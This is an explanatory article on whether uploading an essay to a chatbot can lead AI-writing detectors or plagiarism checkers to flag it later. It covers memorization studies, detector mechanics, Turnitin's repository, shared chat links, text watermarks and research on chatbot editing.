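A company that may train on a chat won't necessarily do so, and the policies give no figure for how many eligible chats end up in training data. What a model learns from a chat also depends on the type of training. Google describes reviewers who judge Gemini's answers and suggest better ones, which help its models respond better. In that kind of training, the model learns to produce the reviewer's answer and need not learn to predict the wording of the student's essay, which is part of the question. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations, but doesn't explain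 there whether the model learns to predict users' messages as well as the replies.

If a student uploads an essay to a chatbot on Monday and submits it on Friday, the company is very unlikely to have collected the chat, trained a new model on it and released that model in between. The worry makes more sense for an essay checked months or years later.

### How much one text changes a model

Training a language model to predict text slightly adjusts the model's values at each position in the text to make the actual next token more probable. One essay produces a few thousand of these adjustments among trillions, and later texts push the same values in other directions. But if the same passage appears many times, its adjustments add up. The model can eventually assign a probability close to 1 to each next token in the passage, and may be able to reproduce it word for word.

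Researchers use membership tests to estimate from a model's probabilities whether a particular text was in its training data. They usually don't know for certain which texts the developer used. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by working with the team that was training CroissantLLM from scratch. The model has 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable values), and the team trained it on 3 trillion tokens of English, French and computer code.

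The researchers took old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and randomly chose 500 to include in the training data and 500 to leave out. The books in their collection averaged about 98,000 tokens, roughly fifty times the length of a 1,400-word essay. They then ran two existing membership tests and reported the AUC, here the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen book from the training data above one that was left out. Guessing would give 0.5, and the two tests scored 0.51 and 0.52, so the researchers could barely tell from them whether a whole book had been in the training data.

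Meeus and colleagues inserted computer-generated passages into other books to see what would leave a trace. Each book got one unique passage, repeated up to 1,000 times. The table gives the AUC for the most successful of their three tests, which divides the model's average surprisal on a passage by LLaMA-2 7B's average surprisal on the same passage.

| Length of passage | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
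|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Even 100 copies of a 50-token passage, about three lines of an essay, did not raise the result clearly above chance. The same was true of real 50-token excerpts from the books, which scored 0.49. Giving the test the 100 tokens before each computer-generated passage raised the figure for 100 copies from 0.52 to 0.58. The 0.55 for a single copy of a 100-token passage may be noise rather than a weak trace, since the other two tests gave 0.48 and 0.46.

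A student who uploads ten drafts of an essay is closer to the second column than the first. But developers commonly remove duplicates from training data. Meeus and colleagues note that most do this for whole documents, so slightly different drafts might all remain even if identical uploads might count as one.

### Would a larger model remember more?

The main objection to applying these results to ChatGPT is model size. The same two tests that failed on CroissantLLM had reached AUCs of 0.86 on OpenLLaMA and 0.88 on GPT-3 in earlier work. Meeus and colleagues attribute the difference to CroissantLLM's small number of parameters relative to its training data. LLaMA 7B has about five times as many parameters and trained on a similar amount of text. The length of training also matters, since the AUC for passages with 1,000 copies was still rising when training ended.

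Leading chatbots are probably much larger than CroissantLLM, so one of them might retain a measurable trace of a single essay. But the earlier tests involved books and papers, which often exist online in many copies and quotations. The researchers also couldn't choose at random which texts the developers had used. Meeus and colleagues found that, in a large public text collection, passages that appear more often also tend to be more predictable. A study that simply compares common passages with rare ones therefore can't easily separate the effect of repetition from the effect of predictable wording.

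Even if training on an essay left a reliable trace, that wouldn't make the essay look AI-written. A membership test, which checks whether a text was in the training data, only needs the model to rate the essay slightly more predictable than it otherwise would have, while a detector needs the essay to be about as predictable as a chatbot's own writing. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares two Falcon models, gives human texts an average score of around 1 and flags texts that score below 0.901. If the baseline stayed the same, a typical human essay would need an average surprisal about 10% lower to be flagged. For an essay that averages 3 bits per token, that is a fall of 0.3 bits, so the model would have to rate each token about 23% more probable on average.

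An essay full of unusual wording may be easier for a model to remember, but it's also the kind that detectors are least likely to flag in the first place. For 100-token passages with 1,000 copies, the AUC was about 0.8 for the least predictable passages and 0.65 for the most predictable.

### Famous texts that look machine-written

Memorization affects detectors when a text is famous enough. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on 11 human texts that they thought models had probably memorized, and it classified three of them as machine-written. The table shows seven of the 11. The score is the log-perplexity divided by the baseline, the log cross-perplexity.

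| Text | Log-perplexity | Baseline | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 | Machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.81 | Machine |
| Snippet from the series *Cosmos* | 2.39 | 2.83 | 0.85 | Machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" (song) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 0.92 | Human |
| Snippet from a Harry Potter book | 2.59 | 2.69 | 0.97 | Human |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
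| "To Fall in Love with You" (unreleased song) | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

The Constitution and the speech were extremely predictable to Falcon, which fits memorization. "Blowin' in the Wind" was almost as predictable, yet Binoculars classified it as human. Memorization lowers both the perplexity and the baseline, because a model that has memorized a lyric gives nearly all the probability to the right next word. Dividing perplexity by the baseline cancels much of the effect. A detector that used perplexity alone would be more likely to flag memorized texts as AI-written.

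The *Cosmos* snippet is a less convincing example. Its log-perplexity was similar to that of the Harry Potter snippet, which passed. Its score was low mainly because its baseline was high, so memorization may explain only two of the three flags. Hans and colleagues also chose the 11 texts by hand, so three flags out of 11 is not an error rate for famous writing in general.

The opening chapter of Dickens's novel is a better comparison for the student's worry. The book has been out of copyright for generations, and copies are all over the web. Measured with Falcon, the chapter was still about as surprising as the baseline, and its score was close to the human average. A private essay with one copy in the training data would have far less influence on a model.

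Whether flagging a memorized text is a mistake depends partly on what the detector is used for. Hans and colleagues suggest that such a flag may be useful for catching plagiarism but harmful when removing AI writing from a collection. For a student who wrote an original essay, it would be a false positive.

Trained classifiers can learn to recognize familiar human texts as human. Wikipedia is a good test because developers routinely train language models on it. Retraining Pangram on its own mistakes removed nearly all of its false positives on Wikipedia articles. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram flagged no excerpts from novels, some of which are probably in the training data of current chatbots. These results are evidence that being in training data isn't enough to make a commercial classifier flag a text, although neither test examined the most famous passages separately.

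### The detector uses a different model

Even if ChatGPT had memorized an essay perfectly, a detector's score for that essay would change only if the score depended on ChatGPT. Binoculars uses two fixed Falcon models from 2023, so training ChatGPT on an essay uploaded in 2026 can't change the Binoculars score. Chen and Khisti's detector, SurpMark, normally uses GPT-2 Large, which dates from 2019, so its score wouldn't change either.

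Turnitin's detector doesn't use a chatbot's probabilities either, because it is a separate network that the company trained itself. Turnitin publishes a list of more than 30 chatbot models whose writing it can detect, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, but the detector needs only the essay and its own network to produce a score.

Training a chatbot on an essay could conceivably lead indirectly to a detector flagging it. When a new chatbot comes out, detector developers add texts it generates to their AI examples. If one of their requests happened to make the chatbot recite long passages of a student's essay, the detector might learn to associate those passages with AI. But the chatbot would have to memorize the essay more thoroughly than Meeus and colleagues' model memorized a short passage, even after training on 100 copies of it. That one example among millions would also have to affect the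 detector noticeably.

If a student publishes an essay on the open web, it could end up in the training data of a scoring model used by a future zero-shot detector, whatever the student's chatbot settings. Hans and colleagues suggest that modern language models learn largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The essay would still usually be a single copy among billions of pages.

The only common check that uses a chatbot's own model is an instructor asking ChatGPT whether it wrote the essay. As described earlier, that method is unreliable for reasons unrelated to the student's upload.

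### A small effect in SurpMark

Some researchers consider training data a possible cause of false positives. Chen and Khisti list it as a limitation of SurpMark, a detector that examines how predictable and surprising tokens follow one another. If the scoring model was trained on a human text, the text's surprisals may vary less from one token to the next, as they do in machine-written text, and the detector might then flag it more easily.

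They measured this variation as the average change in surprisal between neighbouring tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\left|s_t - s_{t-1}\right|$$

Here T is the number of tokens and s_t is the surprisal of token t. A lower average change means smoother text. A text with surprisals of 1, 2, 1 and 3 has changes of 1, 1 and 2, which average 1.33. A text with surprisals of 2, 4, 1 and 5 has changes of 2, 3 and 4, which average 3.

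Chen and Khisti used human-written answers from Dolly, a collection released in 2023. They compared GPT-2 Large, which is four years older than Dolly and almost certainly hadn't trained on the answers, with Qwen-2-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 that might have. They split the texts into a reference set, which SurpMark uses for comparison, and a test set.

| Texts and scoring model | Reference set | Test set |
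|---|---|---|
| Human texts, GPT-2 Large | 2.79 | 2.86 |
| Human texts, Qwen-2 | 2.74 | 2.80 |
| Machine texts, Qwen-2 | 2.12 | 2.06 |

The human texts were slightly smoother for the newer model, by 0.05 in one set and 0.06 in the other, which is about 8% of the difference between human and machine texts. SurpMark also separated human from machine writing a little less well with the newer scoring model. Its AUROC fell from 93.0 to 90.5 (out of 100) on texts from one chatbot model and from 95.1 to 92.7 on texts from another.

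The direction of these changes fits the limitation that Chen and Khisti describe, but the experiment can't show that training exposure caused them. The two scoring models also differ in size, age and training method, any of which could change the surprisals. Chen and Khisti didn't establish that Qwen-2 had trained on the Dolly answers or report how many human texts crossed the threshold because of the change. Even if exposure caused the whole change, the effect was small compared with the gap between human and machine writing.

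### If chatbots trained on many students' essays

If a company trained its chatbot to predict the text of millions of student essays, the chatbot could learn to write more like students, and detectors would be less able to distinguish their writing. One essay would not have this effect. The change would affect students whether or not they had uploaded anything, so opting out would not protect an individual.

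In the earlier four-style example, a detector that flagged the two most regular styles caught 80% of AI essays and wrongly flagged 20% of human ones. Now suppose the chatbot's writing moves a tenth of the way towards human writing.

| Style | Human essays | AI essays before | AI essays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most irregular) | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 15% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 28.5% |
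| 4 (most regular) | 5% | 50% | 45.5% |

The same detector now catches 74% of AI essays. It still wrongly flags 20% of human essays, because human writing hasn't changed. False positives rise only if the vendor tries to get detection back to 80%. The detector would then have to flag about 36% of the essays in style 2 as well, which would raise its false-positive rate to about 31%. A vendor that keeps its false-positive rate fixed, as Turnitin says it aims to do, would miss more AI writing.

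Newer chatbots write more like people by at least one measure. Chen and Khisti compared how often tokens of each level of surprisal, or unpredictability, occur in human and machine texts. In two collections, the divergence from human writing was roughly 15 and 30 times smaller for GPT-5-chat than for GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. The order in which surprisals follow one another still differed, and SurpMark relies on that difference. The comparison is no reason to think that student essays caused the change, because the two models differ in size, design and every stage of training. Training a chatbot to give better answers may also move its prose towards or away from the way students write.

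### Why an unchanged essay can get a different score later

A student's essay may pass a detector in September, be uploaded to ChatGPT, and then get an AI score of 30% in November with no changes to the file. The detector may have changed between the two checks, so the upload isn't necessarily the cause.

Turnitin says its AI percentages are likely to change as it updates its model to detect newer chatbots. A stored score changes only when someone resubmits the document, so a new score on an old essay usually means that someone ran it through a newer version of the detector. In this example, Turnitin released a new English model in October 2026, between the two checks.

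An update can flag different human essays even if it doesn't make more mistakes overall. Suppose the old and new models each wrongly flag 0.5% of human essays, or 50 in every 10,000. If only half of those are the same essays, the new model will flag 25 that the old one passed and pass 25 that the old one flagged. Turnitin's tests on 700,000 old papers before each release can keep the overall rate of false flags low without preventing such changes.

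The 20% cutoff can make a small change look large. In the 56-sentence essay from earlier, 11 flagged sentences give a score of 19.6%, which appears only as an asterisk. If the detector flags one more, the score becomes 21.4% and all 12 sentences are highlighted. The student might think the essay had gone from clean to one-fifth AI, even though the detector changed its assessment of only one sentence.

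The file format can also affect the result. Turnitin advises instructors to have all students submit in the same format so that it processes their work uniformly. A Word document and a PDF of the same essay may produce slightly different text, for example if headers or line breaks end up among the sentences. A fair comparison therefore uses the same file and detector.

An instructor can check whether an update explains a new score by comparing the date of each report with Turnitin's release notes. Resubmitting several older essays by other students, with their permission, would also help. If some of those scores changed too, the update is a more likely explanation than the upload. If none changed, that would not prove that the upload was responsible, because an update can change one essay's score without changing the others.

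### How to test the worry directly

The evidence so far is about separate steps in the chain. A direct test would compare uploaded essays with similar essays that nobody had uploaded. Researchers could collect new essays written under supervision, so that they knew who wrote them, and randomly divide them into groups:

- Essays that nobody shows to a chatbot.
- Essays uploaded once to a personal account that allows training.
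- Essays uploaded once to a personal account with training turned off.
- Essays uploaded ten times, in separate chats, to accounts that allow training.

The researchers would ask the chatbot only for comments and discard its replies, so that none of its wording entered the essays. They would run every essay through several detectors on the first day, then run the same files through the same detectors on a single later day, after the chatbot company had released models trained on data from after the upload date. Any detector update would affect all the groups, so the important result would be whether scores rose more for the uploaded essays than for those that stayed private. The group with training turned off would help separate the effect of training from anything else that happens to uploaded files.

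If uploading doubled the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the experiment would need about 2,300 essays in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could use far fewer with a detector that reports an exact score for every text, because they could look for small shifts below the threshold. Turnitin is less suitable because its reports hide scores from 1% to 19%.

In a cheaper laboratory version, researchers could take an open language model, train it further on half of the essays, and use that same model as the scoring model in a zero-shot detector. They could repeat the experiment with one, ten and 100 copies of each essay. This would give the detector far more access to any traces the essays left in the model than Turnitin has with ChatGPT. If essays included once in the training data still passed as often as those left out, a student would have little reason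 to fear that an upload had trained a detector against them. If many were flagged, the researchers could see how many copies that took and compare the number with what students actually upload.

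## Can a stored copy of an uploaded essay cause a later match?

If a company keeps a copy of an uploaded essay, a later check that searches the collection holding that copy may match the essay with itself, even if no model has changed. Whether this can happen depends on where the student uploaded the essay.

### Drafts in Turnitin's repository

An essay can match an earlier copy of itself in Turnitin's repository of student papers. Suppose a student submits the same essay to a writing course in October and a history course in December. If the writing course's assignment saves papers to the repository, the history instructor will see a similarity score near 100%, with an earlier student paper as the source.

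Within a single class, Turnitin hides matches to a student's own earlier submissions by default, so that students can hand in early drafts safely. Turnitin's *Why is a student's paper matching against their own previous submission?* explains that instructors can still find these matches under "Excluded sources" and restore them. If the submissions are in different classes and at least one of the assignments saves papers, Turnitin doesn't exclude the match automatically, and the instructor has to remove it by hand.

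Turnitin says a draft and a final version in the same class should not match, but this default exclusion doesn't seem to work every time. Oxford Brookes University's *Why are submissions showing 100% similarity scores in a Coursework dropbox?* tells staff that the most common cause is a draft dropbox set to "Standard repository" instead of "No repository". The difference may come from how a university's course system connects to Turnitin, but students can't count on the exclusion. The London School of Economics describes another way a student can get a 100% score. If a student submits to the wrong course by mistake and then to the right one, the second submission scores 100% unless staff get the first one deleted beforehand.

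Instructors can prevent these matches by not storing drafts. The CUNY School of Professional Studies tells its instructors to set "Submit papers to" in the assignment's Turnitin options to "Do not store the submitted papers". Turnitin still compares the draft with its collections, and the student can still see the Similarity Report, but the draft does not become a source for later checks. Turnitin then can't detect when another student reuses the paper or the same student submits it in a different course.

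Turnitin does not accept deletion requests from students. A student who wants a paper deleted has to give its submission ID to the instructor, who has to pass the request to the institution's administrator. A student who only wants to replace a draft can resubmit to the same assignment, which overwrites the draft. According to Imperial College London, a deleted paper no longer appears in future matches, and the deletion becomes permanent after 30 days.

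The AI check doesn't add papers to this collection. Turnitin says it has no separate repository for AI detection and that each institution decides whether to store its students' papers. It keeps the AI score and the highlighted passages as part of the Similarity Report. The similarity and AI scores don't affect each other, so a final version that matches a stored draft word for word gets a high similarity score, but the match doesn't change its AI score.

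### What other detectors keep

Some students run an essay through a detector before submitting it, which puts a copy on another company's servers. GPTZero keeps texts that people enter on its website and uses them "in aggregate" to improve the service, according to GPTZero's *Are you storing data from API calls?* It does not keep texts that other software sends to it unless the customer turns on a setting that saves them.

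GPTZero also says that checking an essay there will not lead plagiarism checkers to flag it, because it shares no data with third parties. That is plausible, since Turnitin can't match an essay with a copy it doesn't have. However, the assurance doesn't cover GPTZero's own AI results.

Pangram stores texts so that users can see their past results. Pangram's *Data Privacy* states that the company keeps them while the account is active, lets users delete them from their history, and never shares or sells them. When a school connects Pangram to its course system, the company also stores information that links each submission to a student.

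### Could a detector learn from a submitted essay?

If a detector company added a student's original essay to its training examples, the effect would depend on the label. A "human" label would make the detector slightly more likely to pass the essay later, while an "AI" label would make the detector more likely to flag it. The essay could be mislabelled as AI if the company used its current detector to label new submissions, because each false positive would then become an "AI" example for the next version.

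Pangram says its training data includes nothing users submit, which rules out a later match through training. GPTZero generates its AI examples with chatbots, so it knows where those came from, but its phrase "in aggregate" leaves open whether it also trains on users' texts. Turnitin trains its model on a "vast inhouse corpus of academic data" and adjusts it based on real submissions. It doesn't disclose which submissions it uses or how it decides that one written since ChatGPT's release is human. Papers written before then can be identified as human by their date.

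One mislabelled essay would probably have little effect on a detector with a training collection as large as GPTZero's, because thousands of other examples of student writing would outweigh it. Mislabelling a whole type of writing would be more serious. If a company labelled hundreds of wrongly flagged reflective logs as AI-written, the next version of its detector might flag more of them, whether or not their writers had ever used the service. Turnitin's tests on old papers could reveal an error on that scale, but not one affecting a single essay.

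### Private chats and shared links

Turnitin doesn't search private chats with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so pasting an essay into one can't produce a match in the Similarity Report. But a chat can become a web page if the user creates a link to share it.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT users who shared a conversation could tick a box to let search engines find it. Fast Company found thousands of these conversations in Google's results, some with details that could help identify the user. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who called the feature a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. OpenAI removed the feature and began working to get the chats out of search engines, as Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* reported.

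Counts of the exposed ChatGPT conversations differ widely. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500, while Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot*, cites a Forbes figure of almost 100,000. The exposure affected only chats that users had chosen to share.

Nolan's article is about a third company, Anthropic. In July 2026, Reddit users found that a certain search phrase brought up a long list of shared Claude chats on Google. Claude's share button saves a snapshot of the conversation at its own web address. Anthropic says nobody can guess these addresses, but also that a shared chat is public and other services may archive it. The search soon stopped working, but many of the links still opened.

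A shared chat could affect a student's similarity score only if Turnitin had copied the page into its own collection of web pages. A page's appearance in Google's results doesn't show that Turnitin copied it, and none of the reports mentions a student whose essay matched a shared chat. If an essay did match one, the source card would link to the conversation, where an instructor would see the essay in the user's message, above the chatbot's reply. That could help the student show that the essay's wording came before the reply, but it would also reveal that the student had consulted a chatbot. Making the link private later might not help if Turnitin had already copied the page.

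### A searchable log of chatbot replies

A chatbot company could also build a check that searches its own records. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that the company store every reply its model produces. Software would convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To check an essay, the software would convert it in the same way and find the most similar reply in the log. It would flag the essay if

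$$\max_i \; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(y'),\, f(y_i)\big) > T$$

where y′ is the essay, y_i is the i-th stored reply, f is the conversion into numbers, and T is the threshold. An exact copy of a stored reply scores 1.0. Paraphrasing lowers the score, so the company might set T well below 1 to catch reworded copies. A lower T also flags more human writing that merely resembles something the chatbot once wrote.

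The search covers the chatbot's replies, not users' messages. If a student uploads an essay and the chatbot answers with five comments, only the comments enter the log. But if the chatbot prints the essay back, the log will contain the student's own words. The similarity scores in the table are invented and assume that the student then submits the original essay unchanged.

| What the chatbot replied | Similarity to the original essay | Flagged at T = 0.75? |
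|---|---|---|
| Five comments on the argument | 0.30 | No |
| A rewritten version, which the student rejected | 0.85 | Yes |
| The same essay with 12 commas corrected | 0.99 | Yes |

The last two results are false positives, because the student submitted only human writing. Raising T to 0.9 would clear the second essay, but more paraphrased AI essays would go undetected. No useful threshold would clear the third, since it is almost identical to text the chatbot printed.

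The company could avoid this mistake by checking the user's message too. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of detection methods, describes a version of the log that stores both the message and the reply. If the essay was already in the message, the chatbot didn't come up with the wording in that chat. A student could try to get around this by pasting in an essay that the same chatbot had written earlier, but the log would also contain that earlier reply.

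The survey says that only the company that runs the model can keep such a log, and that storing everyone's conversations raises privacy concerns. It still finds that the method could be the most accurate where the law allows it, and suggests that courts might use it when a party to a case requests a company's records. The European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, published in June 2026, makes logging optional, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have instead announced watermarks for their chatbots' text.

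### How a watermark gets into text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. It adds no hidden characters, so it survives copying and pasting. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". A chatbot normally uses a random number to make such choices, but with a watermark it uses a secret key and the few preceding words. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can check whether the choices follow the pattern more often than chance would explain.

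The arithmetic is easiest to follow in an early design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, which Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, summarizes. At each position, the key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green tokens. If the lists are of equal size, about half the tokens in an unmarked text will be green. For a text with n tokens, g of them green, the detector calculates

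$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

A 200-token passage with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2. An unmarked passage would score that high by chance about once in 90,000 times. Anthropic uses a version of a different method, Google's SynthID-Text, which chooses among plausible next tokens by comparing their secret scores. Like the green-token method, it depends on the model having several suitable words to choose from.

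Uploading an essay to a chatbot doesn't alter the student's file or add any of the chatbot's words to it. If the student submits that file, it contains no watermark for a detector to find. This is true even if the chatbot printed the essay back with corrections, as long as the student ignored the reply. In that case, a search of the chatbot's logs could flag the essay, but a watermark detector would be no more likely to flag it than any other human text.

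Now suppose the student submits the chatbot's reprint instead, in which 20 of the essay's 1,800 tokens have changed. When a chatbot copies text, the next word is almost fully determined, so the watermark can affect only the corrections. If 65% of the 20 new tokens are green, the expected total rises from 900 to 903. A detector that allows 1% false positives would need about 950 to flag the essay, so it would almost certainly pass unless it was already close to that level by chance. If the chatbot had written all 1,800 tokens with the same 65% green share, the expected total would be about 1,170.

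Translation is different because the chatbot chooses every word. If a student wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it into English, the translation would carry a watermark throughout. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* therefore warns that a detected mark does not show that Claude was the original author. The mark also does not contain the uploaded text. InfoQ (2026) reports that it encodes neither the user's identity nor the prompt.

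Watermark detectors can still wrongly flag human writing by chance. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. At that setting, it would flag about one unmarked passage in 100. Unlike the errors of ordinary AI detectors, these should depend little on how predictable the writing is, because the secret key determines which words count. A learner of English who wrote without AI should face about the same risk as anyone else.

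Editing quickly weakens the watermark. Hamamoto cites press reports that replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection in OpenAI's tests from about 92% to 66%. The 17% in Rijo's title is the detection rate after a quarter of the words had changed. So the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Watermarks in use in 2026

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024. The other two companies followed after 2 August 2026, when an EU rule began requiring AI companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The table shows the situation around the start of December.

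| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Replies in the Gemini app and website | Google's public check accepts images, video and audio, but not pasted text |
| Anthropic | Replies from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organizations, including educational ones, in a private preview |
| OpenAI | Replies from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, for eligible users in the EU, in a rollout that began in October | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

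OpenAI calls its watermark textGrain. *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that software developers anywhere can turn it on for text they generate through OpenAI's models. A ChatGPT reply to a student in the United States would normally carry no watermark, but a reply from a current Claude model would.

Vappingo's *Are AI Companies Watermarking Their Outputs?* (2026), a guide by a proofreading company, notes that Turnitin's AI check does not look for any company's watermark. Each company's detector recognizes only its own mark, so a school would need access to three systems to check an essay for all three marks.

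Companies that sign the EU code must offer a free detection tool, and PPC Land reports that the tool must not retain the texts people check. A school that used one would therefore not add its students' essays to another database. The code also gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each company's tool separately.

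## What happens when a chatbot edits the essay?

Uploading an essay to a chatbot does not change the text a detector checks, as long as the student submits the original file. If the student includes some of the chatbot's wording, the text changes, and how much depends on the kind of help the student accepted.

### One paragraph, three kinds of help

Suppose a history student has written this paragraph, which contains three small mistakes. All the text in the example is invented.

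> The canal did not make Manchester rich on it's own. The coal was already there, and so was the mill owners money. What the canal changed was the price of coal, which fell by about half, so a owner could put a steam engine in the middle of town instead of beside a river.

The student could ask a chatbot for comments. It might reply that the paragraph gives no date for the fall in price, so the student looks one up and adds "after 1761". The wording, including any mistakes, is still the student's own.

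The student could instead ask for spelling and grammar corrections and accept them. "It's" becomes "its", "owners" becomes "owners'" and "a owner" becomes "an owner". Standard English allows only one form in each place, so a careful friend would have made the same corrections.

Or the student could ask the chatbot to make the paragraph sound better and paste in the reply:

> The canal was central to reshaping Manchester's economy, though it did not make the town prosperous on its own. Coal and capital were already available, but the price of coal fell by roughly half, so mill owners could install steam engines in the middle of town instead of beside rivers.

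| What the student submits | Words | Words the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with a date added after the chatbot's comment | 56 | 0 |
| The original, with the corrections accepted | 54 | 3 |
| The reworded version | 57 | 31 |

The reworded version keeps 26 of the student's words in their original order, many of them common words like "the" and "of". It also keeps the student's argument that the coal and money were already there, the price halved, and engines could then move away from the river. The model added only one claim, that the canal played a "pivotal role".

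A detector receives only the 57 words. Its score can reflect the 31 words the model chose, because chatbots tend to choose such words, but the text does not show who thought of the argument. If another student had typed "write a paragraph about the canal and Manchester" and happened to get the same reply, the detector would give both paragraphs the same score, although only one of the students had worked out the argument.

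*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, each word has one author, and software can look for the boundary. If a chatbot rewords a person's paragraph, both have contributed to every sentence, so labelling each sentence "human" or "AI" doesn't make sense. Turnitin nevertheless gives each sentence one of those two labels.

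### Corrections that grow into rewriting

In the corrected version above, the chatbot fixes only the mistakes, but chatbots often change more. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students wrote in 2021. An expert had commented on each draft, and the students had revised their own work. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

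The researchers measured how much each revision changed the draft's word frequencies, with 0 meaning no change. Most of the students' own revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.476, although it distorted the essays' meaning less than the other two models. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut the share of pronouns by 31–56% and raised the share of adjectives by 40–87%.

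One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the comparison, so the student's conclusion no longer follows. The expert's comments, which also covered claims and evidence, may have led the models to change more than grammar. But the models added even more emotional language without the comments.

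Asking for advice had much less effect. In a second experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a chatbot. About half of those 55 used it for information or advice, for a limited amount of text, or not at all. When software mapped the essays by meaning, these light users' essays fell among those by people who had no chatbot, while heavy users' essays formed a separate cluster. Abdulhai and colleagues didn't run these essays through a detector, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would pass.

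### The Notre Dame study

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested how detectors respond when AI rewrites human-written text. The researchers, at the University of Notre Dame, collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote three new versions of each: one from the abstract alone, one from the abstract and the full article, and one from the article alone.

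The researchers counted a text as flagged if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of flagged texts.

| Version | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Refined from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Refined with the article as context | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
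| New, written from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Neither detector flagged any of the 306 older originals. With that many texts, the actual false-positive rate could still be about 1%. The flags on recent originals may be false positives or correct detections, because nobody knows which authors had used AI.

Refining the older abstracts was enough for Pangram to flag most of them and GPTZero more than a third, although researchers had done all the scientific work and written the originals. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped. For the recent abstracts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of refined versions flagged from 85.1% to 79.8% for Pangram and from 49.4% to 48.2% for GPTZero.

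Pangram flagged refined versions of the recent abstracts about 16 percentage points more often than refined versions of the older ones. AI wording already in the originals could explain some of this difference. If every flagged original had stayed flagged after refinement and the rest had been flagged at the same rate as the older abstracts, Pangram would have flagged about 70% of the refined recent abstracts instead of 80%. Some of the unflagged originals may have contained AI wording that Pangram missed, or researchers may now write more like chatbots.

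The recent abstracts also differed by field. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is Pangram's and the second is GPTZero's.

| Field, 2023–25 | Originals flagged | Refined from the abstract alone, flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2.1% / 1.1% | 73.7% / 46.3% |
| Computer science | 9.6% / 6.0% | 69.9% / 36.1% |
| Political science | 24.1% / 15.2% | 86.1% / 54.4% |
| Theology | 26.6% / 15.2% | 92.4% / 58.2% |

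Karr and colleagues tell institutions to expect more flags on prose outside the sciences. They found that texts with more long words and more words from a standard academic vocabulary list tended to score higher. But they calculated this for originals and AI versions together, so it doesn't show that such words raise the scores of human writing. Neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts from political science and theology, which is evidence against a simple effect of style. Greater use of AI in those fields is at least as likely to explain the recent gap.

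The prompt also matters. Karr and colleagues call the refined versions lightly edited, and in their conclusion they describe such help as "acceptable AI-assisted editing". But they had told Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it would "sound better and more human-like", and to make at least some changes. They acknowledge in their appendix that this is closer to light generative rewriting than to correcting grammar. The figures of 64–80% and 38–49% are therefore evidence about the reworded canal paragraph, but provide little evidence about the one with three corrections.

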